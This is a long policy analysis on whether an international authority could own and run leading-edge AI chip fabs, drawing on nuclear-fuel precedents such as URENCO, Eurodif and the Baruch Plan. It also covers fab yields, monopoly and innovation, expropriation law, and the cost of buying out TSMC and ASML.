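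The exposure of Khan's network renewed interest in international ownership. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, attributes the debate that followed largely to fear that more countries would acquire enrichment and similar technologies. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, asked experts from 26 countries to study the options. In 2005 they concluded that URENCO's model suited partners that already had their own technology, while Eurodif's suited groups in which most did not. Their proposals ranged from better long-term supply contracts to new jointly owned plants.

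Governments carried out only the less ambitious ideas. In 2007 Russia and Kazakhstan founded an international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia, and Armenia and Ukraine later joined. The three smaller partners each took 10 per cent, while Russia kept 70 per cent and all the technology. The IAEA, which owns no enrichment plant, opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 and stocked it two years later with 90 tonnes of IAEA-owned low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor. Countries can buy from the bank if political events cut off their normal supply, but none is known to have done so.

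### Fabs with several owners

TSMC already has partners in two fabs. It owns 86.5 per cent of the company that runs its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, and Sony, Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso own the rest. It owns 70 per cent of its venture in Dresden, Germany, where the engineering company Bosch and the European chipmakers Infineon and NXP own 10 per cent each. Kumamoto began volume production at the end of 2024, and Dresden should follow in late 2027. The Japanese government promised up to 476 billion yen for the first Kumamoto fab, and Germany promised up to 5 billion euros for Dresden, but neither government received shares.

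Both fabs resemble Eurodif because the partners are mainly customers who want a secure supply, and TSMC keeps control of the process. The fabs make chips for cars, cameras and industrial equipment with processes several generations behind the leading edge. In Dresden, TSMC and its partners agreed to give priority to certain European orders in a supply crisis. A government can therefore get some claim on a fab's output without owning a share of the fab.

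The partnership between two memory companies, Japan's Kioxia and America's SanDisk, is closer to URENCO. They and their predecessors have shared fabs in Japan for more than twenty years. They develop processes together, take roughly half the output each and compete to sell it. In 2017 Western Digital, which then owned SanDisk, claimed a right to veto the sale of its partner's memory business, and the two settled after months of fighting. Competitors can evidently share valuable manufacturing recipes, though these two are based in allied countries and courts can enforce their contracts.

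The table applies each model to a fab.

| Matter | Fab on URENCO's model | Fab on Eurodif's model | Kumamoto and Dresden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One per government, unanimous on exports, sites and new owners | Host country's company decides most matters | TSMC has the majority |
| Output | Managers sell to approved customers | Members take and pay for chips in proportion to their shares | TSMC serves its partners and other customers |
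| Process recipes | Partners share them, or a separate company holds them | Host only | TSMC only |
| Staff | From all member countries, after vetting | Mostly from the host | TSMC's experts and local recruits |
| Export consent | All member governments | Host government | Host government; Taiwan also controls TSMC's technology |

Unanimous voting works best in a small group. Suppose, for illustration, that each government independently objects to one proposal in twenty. Three governments would all agree to about 86 per cent of proposals (0.95³), ten to 60 per cent and thirty to 21 per cent. Rivals would probably object more often. A chip authority with many members would have to limit unanimity to a few decisions, such as sharing a chipmaking recipe with a new country.

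URENCO's division between politics and business would also be harder to maintain at a fab. Its governments decide who may buy enriched uranium and which secrets the company may share, while its managers decide how much to sell. The number of accelerators a fab makes is a business decision, but an AI treaty might limit it. The governments would then have to approve the production plan, and the managers could not respond freely to demand.

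### Allies, customers and rivals

URENCO has been a commercial success. It had orders worth 27.3 billion euros in mid-2026, according to URENCO's *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026). But its founders were military allies with similar technology, and they could exclude everyone else. Eurodif brought together a supplier and its customers. Neither company included both the United States and the Soviet Union, whose rivalry was the main problem the Board of Consultants was trying to solve.

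National enrichment plants also remained legal under both arrangements. The United States, the Soviet Union and China continued to enrich uranium on their own, and the limited monopoly in URENCO's treaty bound only its three member governments. A new enrichment plant elsewhere was therefore not the danger signal that the Acheson–Lilienthal board had intended. A jointly owned fab would likewise be just another supplier unless its members agreed to close, transfer or strictly limit their other leading-edge fabs.

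The countries that host nearly all of today's leading-edge production could agree among themselves to own fabs jointly, with a commercial monopoly like URENCO's. They would control most of the world's accelerators without needing China's consent, but China would have good reason to regard the arrangement as a cartel and to keep building its own industry.

Including China would require choosing between the two models. If China joined on URENCO's terms, it would learn the manufacturing methods that American export controls are meant to keep from it. If it joined on Eurodif's terms, it would depend on chips from a fab in a country it did not trust, as Iran did for enriched uranium.

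A black-box fab in China might be a compromise. The United States accepted foreign centrifuges on its own soil under rules that limited what it could learn from them. But it was an ally of the owners, had its own enrichment technology and had little reason to seize the plant. China would have much more to gain from learning how the equipment worked, and the foreign engineers who knew the recipes would be living there.

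## Whether an internationally owned fab could keep up technically

Leading-edge chipmaking changes so quickly that a jointly owned fab could be out of date before its owners agreed on the next investment. The Board of Consultants saw technical decline as a security threat as well as a commercial problem, because an authority that fell behind might not recognise cheating.

### Leadership as a safeguard

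Barnard and colleagues wanted the Atomic Development Authority to be "in the very forefront of technical competence". They expected an agency with only police duties to fall behind very soon, since its staff would not know enough to spot new dangers. They thought the Authority's staff had to be at least as inventive as anyone who might try to evade its controls, and that running mines, reactors and laboratories would give them the knowledge to do this. They also wanted its scientists to mix freely with those in universities and companies. Baruch went further in the speech that Atomic Archive reproduces, saying that the Authority "must itself be the world's leader" in atomic knowledge and that this lead would give it power beyond its legal rights.

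A chip authority would have to judge which machines and buildings could make AI accelerators, so that it could recognise a secret fab. It would also have to make accelerators good enough that its members did not want fabs of their own. A research laboratory might know enough to recognise a fab, but only a large manufacturer learns how to run one well.

Manufacturing experience would help with detection too. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone whose processor SMIC had made with a seven-nanometre process, without EUV machines. Engineers elsewhere knew the method, but they could only guess how many chips SMIC could make with it. The American commerce secretary said she had no evidence that SMIC could make them at scale. An authority that ran similar machines could have made a better estimate.

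### What a fab has to keep up with

Chipmakers introduce a new leading-edge process every two or three years, and some processes need a new kind of transistor. Around the two-nanometre generation, the gate that switches the current on and off changed from covering three sides of the channel to covering all four, which reduces leakage. A fab for such a process costs $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis*, an American Affairs essay that argues for more public support for Intel.

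Once the machines are in place, engineers have to raise the yield, Y. By the earlier formula, it depends on the area of the die, A, and the number of defects per square centimetre, D:

Y = exp(−A × D)

The largest accelerator dies cover about 8 square centimetres. About 45 per cent of them are good at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, but only about 9 per cent at 0.3.

The table includes a phone-sized die for comparison. The assumptions are the same as in the earlier examples: 62 large dies per wafer, $20,000 per wafer and two dies per accelerator.

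| Defects per cm² | Good dies of 1 cm² | Good dies of 8 cm² | Good large dies per wafer | Cost of processor silicon per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 42 | about $960 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 28 | about $1,440 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% | 6 | about $7,100 |

Real yields can be higher because designers include spare circuits and switch off damaged ones. Nvidia's H100 die, for example, has 144 processing blocks, but the company sells it with at most 132 in use.

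A fab can therefore get good yields on phone chips and poor yields on accelerators. But a low yield would not necessarily stop a state that was evading a treaty, because the state could afford to make accelerators even if it got far fewer from each wafer. Even with 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the processor silicon would cost less than a quarter of the $30,000 or more that an accelerator sells for.

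Defects become rarer as engineers gain experience with a process. Suppose a new process has 0.3 defects per square centimetre after its first 20,000 wafers, and that number falls by 30 per cent each time the total number of wafers doubles. These figures are invented. The process would reach 0.1 defects per square centimetre after about 169,000 wafers. A fab that processed 100,000 wafers a month would get there in less than two months, but one that processed 6,000 a month would take 28 months, by which time the next process would be due.

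Large fabs have other advantages. According to American Affairs, TSMC describes operating costs as low at fabs that start more than 100,000 wafers a month and high at fabs that start about 10,000. A large fab also needs proportionally less spare capacity to keep production going when an EUV machine breaks down.

These economies conflict with the board's idea of strategic balance. TSMC's 325,000 leading-edge wafers a month at the end of 2025 would fill only three fabs of the largest class. If an authority divided that production equally among five countries, each country would process 65,000 wafers a month. The authority could recover some of the lost experience through "copy exactly", a method Intel developed in the 1980s, in which engineers raise the yield at one fab and then reproduce its machines and settings at the others.

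A chipmaker also depends on its suppliers and customers. ASML and other equipment makers develop new machines with the chipmakers that will use them, years before production starts. Customers begin designing their chips before the manufacturing process is finished, using the foundry's design rules and software models. Customers also have to trust the foundry with their designs and order volumes, which has been a problem for Intel because it also designs chips. American Affairs notes that customers might fear Intel would put its own products first or learn from theirs. An authority that designed no chips would avoid this conflict, but its customers would have to show their designs to staff from rival states.

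People learn much of the skill of chipmaking by doing the work, and cannot fully write it down. When the Japanese start-up Rapidus adopted IBM's two-nanometre technology, it sent about 150 engineers to IBM's American facilities for training, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Rapidus’ 2nm Chip Mass Production ‘Progressing as Expected’* (2025). IBM also had about ten engineers at the Rapidus plant in Hokkaido in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*.

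Manufacturing skill can disappear when the work moves elsewhere. *Chips for America* (Yung and Harrison, 2025) quotes Andy Grove, a former head of Intel, as saying that the United States "broke the chain of experience" when it sent manufacturing abroad. A chip authority that closed a fab to limit production might struggle to reopen it later.

### Intel and GlobalFoundries

Intel fell behind despite having money, experienced staff and large production volumes. It planned to introduce its ten-nanometre process in about 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019. It tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area without EUV machines, which meant exposing some layers four or more times, and the yield stayed too low. In 2018 Intel spent $13.5 billion on research and development, including chip design, while TSMC spent less than $3 billion. That year TSMC began volume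 production of a process with a density similar to that of Intel's ten-nanometre process.

Commentators also blame Intel's management. Yung and Harrison argue that managers gradually replaced the company's engineering culture with a managerial one. American Affairs emphasises that Intel missed the markets for phone and AI chips, so its volumes fell just as fabs had to be bigger to be efficient. It estimates that by 2023 Intel's processors would hardly have filled one fab of the largest class. By 2024 other companies made about 30 per cent of the silicon in Intel's products. None of this involved government ownership, so Intel's record mainly shows how hard advanced chipmaking is, even for a company with decades of practice.

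GlobalFoundries is more relevant to public ownership. The government of Abu Dhabi created the company from fabs it bought from the processor maker AMD. In 2015, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip plants. GlobalFoundries stopped work on its seven-nanometre process in August 2018, saying it needed to invest where it had more customers, and AMD moved its most advanced products to TSMC. GlobalFoundries concentrated on older types of chip and made a profit of about $1.4 billion in 2022.

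Abu Dhabi had plenty of money, but its company stopped trying to keep up with the newest chip processes because doing so looked like a poor investment. That was sensible for a commercial owner. A chip authority could not do the same without giving up its purpose, so its members would have to keep paying for new processes even when sales did not cover the cost.

### Rapidus

Rapidus, founded in 2022, is a test of whether a government can create a leading-edge chipmaker almost from nothing. In February 2026 a state agency invested 100 billion yen in it and 32 companies invested 167.6 billion, according to Rapidus (2026). The government invested another 150 billion yen in June. It has a "golden share" that lets it veto major decisions, and its total support should exceed 3 trillion yen, or about $18.8 billion, by March 2028, according to Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip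 Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026). By comparison, TSMC spent around $40 billion on plant and equipment in 2025 alone.

Rapidus has working transistors, but a processor also needs SRAM, fast memory built into the same die. An advanced chip has hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, and tiny deviations can stop them working. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Rapidus had missed a summer deadline for making working cells and was still struggling to control dust in its cleanroom, according to 聯合新聞網's *2奈米技術傳卡關 Rapidus量產恐延後 日本降低對台依賴遇阻*. Rapidus replied that it still aimed to start volume production between October 2027 and March 2028. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, considered that date at risk.

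Finding customers is another difficulty. Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies but had no firm volume orders in July, according to James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. It hopes to attract customers with speed, by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches. Jacobs (2026), in *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans*, calls it an open question whether this can work economically at large volumes.

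The manufacturing problems Bloomberg described are what one would expect from a new company, whoever owned it, so Rapidus is weak evidence against public ownership. It does give an authority a strong reason not to start from scratch, because an authority that built its own fabs would have the same lack of experience. One that bought existing fabs could keep their staff and customers.

### Shared research

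In 1987 fourteen American chip companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, with the Defense Department to catch up with their Japanese rivals. The government paid about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget, until 1996. The members had planned to develop manufacturing processes together but did not want to give competitors their best methods, so SEMATECH turned to improving American chipmaking equipment.

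American companies had regained the largest share of the world chip market by 1993. Economists disagree about how much the SEMATECH consortium contributed, because a trade agreement with Japan and new competition from South Korea also helped. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH reduced its members' own research spending by about $300 million a year, which suggests that it saved them some duplicated work.

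The Flemish government founded imec, a research institute in Belgium, in 1984. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and ASML have all worked with it on methods years away from production, and each chipmaker then develops the results into its own process. Rapidus is also a partner (Nussey, *Le Japon approuve des subventions de 3,9 milliards de dollars*). Imec's income reached about 1 billion euros in 2024, and it is building a 2.5-billion-euro pilot line for processes beyond two nanometres. A publicly supported body can evidently stay at the front of chip research, but imec does not have to manufacture chips in volume, as an internationally owned fab would.

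When TSMC was founded in 1987, Taiwan's government provided nearly half of its capital and the Dutch company Philips more than a quarter. Philips also sold TSMC technology and a production line from a billion-dollar research project with Siemens, according to American Affairs. The Dutch and German governments had paid a third of that project's cost. Philips never brought the memory chip it developed there to market. Siemens did enter the memory business, but the company that later took over that business closed after the 2008 financial crisis.

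TSMC's success shows that a company can lead technically even when a government owns a large stake in it. But Taiwan's government let TSMC's managers run it as a business, and they had to win customers from established competitors. A chip authority with a legal monopoly would not have to compete for customers.

### Monopoly and innovation

Economists have long disagreed about whether monopolies innovate less. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product because the product replaces the monopolist's existing sales. Joseph Schumpeter had argued earlier that large companies with secure profits could better afford research.

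Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon estimated in 2011 that innovation in computer processors would have been 4.2 per cent faster if Intel had not had to compete with AMD, although customers would have paid much more. Because processors last for years, Intel would still have needed better ones to persuade people to replace those they owned. An authority that leased out its accelerators would have less of this incentive, because it would also earn rent from the old ones.

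An essay in American Affairs gives a less favourable account of Intel's dominance. In the 2000s Intel's managers responded to AMD's better processors by paying computer makers large rebates to limit their use of AMD's chips. The essay argues that this distracted Intel from improving its own products.

Competition also protects customers when one company fails. Intel's ten-nanometre delay barely held up the rest of the industry, because TSMC was making comparable chips. If the authority's only process failed in the same way, everyone would have to wait, and the authority's members would struggle to tell whether the delay was avoidable.

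The United States dealt with a similar problem in weapons design, where the government had a monopoly. In 1952 it set up a second laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos. Livermore's first two tests failed, but it went on to design the warhead for Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile. A chip authority could likewise pay two teams to develop each new process, though they would duplicate much of the research.

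American uranium enrichment is a more discouraging precedent. The federal government ran all the country's enrichment plants until the 1990s. In 1985 it abandoned an unfinished centrifuge plant in Ohio, after spending billions of dollars, because it expected lasers to separate isotopes more cheaply. The laser project never led to a commercial plant. The last American diffusion plant kept running until 2013, decades after URENCO had begun using centrifuges commercially, although the board had expected a public authority to be the first to exploit such advances.

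An international body would also have to satisfy many governments. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, belongs to the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and India. The members supply most of the parts from their own industries. They planned to start the machine in about 2016, but they now expect research to begin in 2034. A delay of 18 years would span at least six generations of chips. ITER is attempting something nobody has done before, whereas a chip authority could take over fabs that already work. However, the authority would still face unfamiliar work with each new manufacturing process.

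A monopoly would also have large advantages over anyone trying to evade it. The authority would employ most of the people with leading-edge experience and have first claim on ASML's machines. Its fabs would fill the world's orders, so its engineers would learn from far more wafers than anyone else. A secret fab would process few wafers and get no help from foreign equipment makers. The authority could therefore stay ahead of a secret fab even if its technology fell well short of what competing companies might have achieved.

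An internationally owned fab would have to retain its engineers to keep this lead. Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at TSMC, later worked for Samsung and joined SMIC in 2017, and many in the industry credit him with speeding up progress at both. The 1946 board expected the interest of atomic work to attract the best people. It also wanted to give much weight to geographical and national distribution in recruitment, while Baruch put proven competence first. For leading-edge chips, distribution and competence would conflict at the start, since most of the experienced people live in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

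### If the authority wants slower progress

An authority meant to restrain AI might not want better chips. Hwang (2018) argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that competition and market structure in the chip industry influence the progress of machine learning. If the authority owned the fabs, it could try to slow AI by continuing to make accelerators with today's manufacturing methods and not developing new ones.

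A rival outside the agreement would then start to catch up. If the authority stands still, the time the rival needs to draw level is:

years = ln(authority's lead) ÷ ln(1 + rival's yearly improvement)

The lead here is the authority's transistor density divided by the rival's. TSMC's lead over SMIC is roughly twofold if one compares the process Nvidia uses for its Rubin accelerators with SMIC's best process. The last column of the table shows what happens if the authority keeps improving its process slowly instead of freezing it.

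| Rival's yearly improvement | Frozen process, twofold lead | Frozen process, fourfold lead | Authority improves 10% a year, twofold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 14.5 years | Never |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 7.6 years | 8.0 years |
| 41%, or doubling every two years | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 2.8 years |

After this time the rival would overtake the authority in density, though not necessarily in yield or in the number of accelerators. The rival's progress would probably be uneven. If it had no EUV machines, it might improve for a while and then stall until it had built some. The authority would therefore gain more time by freezing a process that depends on EUV than by freezing an older one.

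A freeze would also undermine the technical leadership that the board considered essential. Engineers who stopped developing new processes would gradually become worse at recognising them. The board accepted a similar conflict when it gave the Authority, whose purpose was to prevent atomic war, a monopoly on weapons research. A chip authority could likewise develop new processes on a pilot line without using them in production. However, engineers learn little about high-volume yield from a pilot line, and each unused process would be a target for theft.

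Limiting the number of accelerators would probably be safer than freezing the process. If accelerators became 20 per cent faster each year, the authority could sell the same amount of computing power annually by making about 17 per cent fewer each year. After five years it would make about 40 per cent of the original number. If it owned the logic fabs, it could use the spare wafers for phone and PC chips, as long as there was enough demand, and its engineers would keep learning from the same total volume. It could switch those wafers back to accelerators if a rival came too close.

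An authority that owned only the packaging plants would have less to keep up with, because private foundries would still compete to improve logic chips. But it would have to learn about new logic processes from those foundries or from inspectors, and the board warned that a controller without its own development work would soon fall behind. A research laboratory like imec, in which foundries and equipment makers took part, could give it some of that knowledge without it having to own a logic fab.

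## Buying out the private chipmakers

Before a chip authority could run a private fab, someone would have to buy it from its shareholders or seize it. The Atomic Development Authority would have had an easier start because the US government already owned the main atomic plants in 1946. Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Oppenheimer's visit to Baruch's home on 5 April 1946. Oppenheimer thought it would be easier to keep the plan within acceptable limits on sovereignty because there were "no vested interests outside of our own".

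The US government owned the Manhattan Project's production plants but not the mines that supplied them. A Belgian company, Union Minière, owned the mine in the Congo that supplied most of the project's uranium. Canada's government had bought out the shareholders of its main uranium company, Eldorado, only in 1944.

Today the leading suppliers at every stage an authority might want to own are listed companies, from ASML in lithography to TSMC in packaging. Taiwan's government holds about 6 per cent of TSMC, and investors around the world hold the rest.

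### The dispute over uranium mines

The Board of Consultants wanted the Authority to own or lease useful deposits of uranium and thorium. In a passage that Atomic Archive reproduces, the board asked how the Authority should compensate nations and individuals for the reserves it took over. The board called such questions extremely difficult and did not specify the terms of payment, though it believed that practical answers could be found.

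Baruch's advisers objected to international ownership itself. Wu's 1972 study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan: U.S. Diplomacy Enters the Nuclear Age*, describes their arguments. Fred Searls, the delegation's mining engineer, doubted that one body could manage all the world's sources of uranium. He was not a neutral judge, since he had worked for Newmont Mining since 1925 and became its president in 1947, according to the Mining and Minerals Education Foundation's *Fred Searls, Jr*. Other mining executives sought Baruch out, and one told him that an international administration would upset wages and struggle to manage staff of different nationalities.

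Hancock, a banker, argued that international ownership violated the rights of private enterprise. He also thought that a country would refuse to give up a mine that was important to its economy and produced uranium only as a by-product. He preferred more inspection and less ownership. Acheson replied that the Soviet Union would never accept inspection as the main safeguard, and they left the matter unresolved.

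In his speech, Baruch asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. He also promised to interfere as little as possible with existing "private, corporate and state relationships", as Evatt reported to the Australian government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. The UN Atomic Energy Commission then moved further from the board's plan, saying in its first report that the international agency need not own mines or unmined ore and that controls should begin once miners had removed the ore. By 1949 the British Foreign Office was suggesting that the West stop offering the Soviet Union international ownership, according to Osborn in *Memorandum of Conversation*.

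Hancock's point about by-products applies strongly to logic fabs, since Taiwan would be giving up an industry that mostly makes products other than accelerators. Under a chip version of the UN commission's compromise, the authority would own only the finished accelerators.

### What counts as expropriation

Expropriation means that a state takes private property for a public purpose. It is direct if the state takes the legal title or occupies the plant, and indirect if the owners keep the title but lose control of the property or nearly all its value. In 1983, for example, a tribunal set up to settle claims between the United States and Iran found that Iran had expropriated an American company's housing project by appointing a manager to run it, even though Iran had never taken the title.

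Ordinary regulation usually requires no compensation, even if it costs companies a lot. The Canadian company Methanex claimed $970 million after California banned a petrol additive, and lost in 2005 because the ban served a public purpose and did not single out foreign firms. A cap on accelerator production that applied to every chipmaker would resemble California's ban. But the authority could not avoid compensation by operating TSMC's fabs without owning them, because an order putting its managers in charge would resemble Iran's takeover.

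Governments have argued for almost a century about how much they owe the owners of property they take over. In 1938, while Mexico was taking over foreign-owned farms and oil companies, the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, insisted on "prompt, adequate and effective" payment. This Hull formula requires the state to pay the full value without long delay, in money that the owner can use abroad. Mexico rejected the formula. Under a 1942 settlement, it paid the American oil companies about $24 million before interest, far less than they had claimed.

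In 1962 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803, under which a state taking over natural resources must pay "appropriate compensation" in line with its own rules and international law. Western governments took this to mean the Hull formula, but many newly independent states thought it allowed them to pay less. Fabs are not natural resources, so the resolution does not directly cover them. A 1974 UN charter extended the "appropriate compensation" standard to foreign property in general, but the United States, Britain and West Germany voted against it.

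Most investment treaties have since settled the argument in the owners' favour. More than 2,000 are in force, and they typically require a state to pay market value for property it takes and allow foreign investors to bring claims before international arbitrators. In the largest award, made in 2014, a tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of the oil company Yukos, but Russia has not paid. Foreign investors own more than 70 per cent of TSMC, and they could bring similar claims if their governments had suitable treaties with the state that took the fabs.

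A state's own citizens must rely on domestic law. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation", which normally means market value. The president also needs legal authority to take property. In 1952 the Supreme Court made Truman return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War because he lacked that authority. The Dutch constitution, which would govern a taking of ASML's headquarters and main factory, requires a law and a prior assurance of compensation. European human rights law gives governments more discretion over the amount. In 1986 the European Court of Human Rights let Britain pay less than full market value for aircraft and shipbuilding companies it had nationalised.

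The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* provided for government control of the production, ownership and use of fissile material. The Atomic Energy Commission could take patents on the production of fissile material if it paid just compensation, according to a text held by the US National Security Agency. Under a later version of the law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Compensation for Private Property Acquired*, the commission decides what to pay for property other than land. An owner who considers the amount too low receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for more. The 1946 act contained similar provisions, according to the Code.

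A chip authority would need something like the 75 per cent rule, because a dispute over the value of a fab could last for years while its machines became outdated. Process recipes would be a bigger problem than patents, which a court can transfer. Companies keep their recipes secret, and a court cannot make an engineer explain how to fix a poor yield.

### Who would take the fabs

An international body can expropriate property only if states give it that power, and states have that power only within their own territory. The members would first have to sign a treaty. Each host state would then pass a law, take the plants in its territory and transfer or lease them to the authority. The host would owe the owners compensation, so it would want the other members to pay their share of it before it took the plants.

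The UN commission worked out part of such a scheme in 1947. Its second report described ownership as "a trust exercised on behalf of signatory States jointly", according to Wu. The treaty would closely limit the agency's right to dispose of the property, and the agency would agree with each state on compensation for uranium and thorium.

The arrangement would be hard to apply to Taiwan, where most of the fabs are. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and China would object to any treaty that treated it as a state. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and it might be able to join a chip authority under a similar label. But neither government would be likely to accept that the other had a sovereign right to expropriate TSMC.

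### What the purchase would cost

The cost of a buyout depends mainly on which measure of value the buyer uses. Market value is what investors would pay, book value is what the company's accounts show after depreciation, and replacement cost is what it would cost to build the same assets again.

TSMC's shares were worth about $1.28 trillion in Taipei at the end of 2025. Processes of five nanometres and below brought in about 60 per cent of its wafer revenue that year, so a proportional share of the company would be worth about $770 billion. That estimate is probably too low, because investors expect most of TSMC's growth to come from its newest processes. ASML was worth about $415 billion on the same date.

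Book value is much lower. TSMC valued its land, buildings and machines at about $100 billion in its accounts at the end of 2024. It spent $41 billion on new ones in 2025 and wrote off roughly $22 billion, which would bring the total to about $119 billion. If three-quarters of that total belonged to the leading-edge fabs, their book value was about $90 billion. ASML's assets exceeded its debts by about €20 billion, or $23 billion.

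Replacing the 325,000 wafers a month that TSMC shipped at the end of 2025 would take 6.5 new leading-edge fabs and cost $130 billion to $195 billion, if each fab processes 50,000 wafers a month and costs $20 billion to $30 billion. ASML's factories account for a small part of its value, so an estimate of its replacement cost should also count research. Its plant, at some €7 billion, and its research spending from 2016 to 2025, at about €27 billion, add up to around $40 billion. But that money could not buy the two decades that ASML and its suppliers spent getting EUV to work.

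| Measure | TSMC's leading-edge fabs | ASML | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value, end of 2025 | about $770 billion | about $415 billion | about $1,185 billion |
| Market value plus a 30% premium | about $1,000 billion | about $540 billion | about $1,540 billion |
| Replacement cost | $130–195 billion | about $40 billion | $170–235 billion |
| Book value | about $90 billion | about $23 billion | about $113 billion |

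Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. At market value, the purchase would cost about twenty months of that spending, and at book value only about eight weeks. The industry could evidently raise the money over a few years, but it is less clear that governments would. If governments split the market-value price in proportion to their contributions to the regular UN budget, the United States would pay about 22 per cent, or $260 billion, and China about 20 per cent, or $237 billion. Much of China's payment would go to American and European investment funds.

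Members could ask the authority to borrow instead. At 5 per cent interest, a debt of $1,185 billion would cost about $59 billion a year. In 2025, ASML earned about $11 billion and TSMC about $55 billion. The leading-edge fabs' proportional share of TSMC's earnings would be $33 billion. Unless profits grew, the authority would fall about $15 billion a year short of covering its interest payments.

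A standard formula for valuing a company shows how much of the price depends on growth:

value = yearly profit ÷ (discount rate − yearly growth)

If investors demand a return of 9 per cent (the discount rate), a value of $770 billion for a business that earns $33 billion a year implies that its profits will grow by about 4.7 per cent a year forever. Without growth, the same business would be worth $367 billion. An authority meant to restrain AI would therefore pay around $400 billion for growth that it might prevent.

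Buying only advanced packaging would be much cheaper. Packaging brought in a little under a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2025, which would put the packaging business's market value at perhaps $100 billion. TSMC has said it spends 10 to 20 per cent of its capital budget on packaging, testing, masks and similar items. From 2023 to 2025, when it built most of its current packaging capacity for accelerators, that came to between $10 billion and $20 billion. TSMC could also demand compensation for any damage to the rest of its business, since customers buy its wafers partly because it can package them.

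### How an announcement would change the price

TSMC's share price rose by 44 per cent during 2025, so a budget fixed at the start of negotiations could be far too small by the end. News of the purchase would raise the price further. In July 2022 France announced that it would buy the 16 per cent of the electricity company EDF that it did not already own. It offered shareholders 53 per cent more than the last price before the announcement. A premium of that size would add about $630 billion to the cost of buying ASML and the leading-edge fabs at market value.

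Shareholders have good reason to hold out in a voluntary purchase. In September 2025 shares in the mining company Lithium Americas almost doubled in a day after Reuters reported that the US government wanted up to a tenth of the company. If investors expect the authority to buy every share eventually, each does better by waiting while the others sell.

A compulsory purchase would avoid this. Many investment treaties set compensation at the market value just before the plan became public, so any rise or fall caused by the news doesn't count. But a treaty on chip production could take years to negotiate, and lawyers would argue about which leak or speech had made the plan public.

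The news might also push the price down, because investors would expect a cap on output. Governments could be tempted to impose the cap first and buy the fabs cheaply afterwards. Arbitrators can treat a series of such steps as one gradual expropriation and award the owners what the fabs were worth before the first step. A more practical danger is that the owners would stop investing. TSMC would have little reason to spend $41 billion a year on fabs it expected to lose. The treaty would need to promise early that the authority would repay all new investment at cost. Otherwise, the authority might buy an outdated company.

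### Cheaper forms of control

Barshefsky, Hundt and colleagues (2025), in *Former Intel board members*, proposed that customers such as Nvidia and Apple, together with Japanese investors and private equity firms, buy Intel's fabs with government support. They feared that TSMC would otherwise have too much power over who received chips and at what price. An authority could raise money from customers in the same way, but customers would want the fabs to make more accelerators, so they would be poor partners for an authority that wanted fewer.

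Sixteen days later, on 22 August 2025, the US government instead agreed to take about 10 per cent of Intel as a whole. It paid $8.9 billion for 433 million shares, using grants it had awarded but not yet paid out. The price was $20.47 a share, compared with a market price of about $24.80 that day. By the end of the year the shares traded at about $37, partly because Nvidia had decided to invest too, and the government's stake was worth about $16 billion.

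The stake gave the government little control. The government received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share, but only if Intel's share of its foundry business fell below 51 per cent. That discourages Intel from selling its fabs but gives the government no say over how many chips they make. A 10 per cent stake in TSMC would have cost about $128 billion at the end of 2025, which is a lot to pay for so little influence.

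A government can also hold a golden share, as Japan's does in Rapidus. The American government demanded one as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in June 2025. It can use the share to block plant closures, and did so that September at a steelworks in Illinois. A chip authority could use golden shares to veto new fabs, the sale of a plant or the transfer of a process to another country. They would cost almost nothing to acquire, but a veto can only block decisions, so the authority could stop TSMC from expanding but could not order it to install a security processor in every package. A golden share in ASML could also face a legal challenge, because European courts have struck down several for restricting investment, though they accept narrow ones that protect public security.

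Leases would give the authority more control. The 1946 board was prepared to lease uranium deposits, and an authority could similarly rent a fab and decide what it produced. Replacing TSMC's operating profit from its leading-edge processes would have required about $37 billion in rent in 2025. TSMC's engineers could continue to run the machines. The Manhattan Project had a comparable arrangement at Hanford, where DuPont built and ran the government's reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

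The authority could also buy all the accelerators the plants made instead of the plants themselves. TSMC could package about 56,000 logic wafers a month at the end of 2025, and at $20,000 each these would cost about $1.1 billion a month. Finished accelerators cost far more because their price includes memory, packaging and the designer's profit. Buying about 1.06 million of them a month at $30,000 each would cost $32 billion a month, though the authority would recover the money when it sold or leased them.

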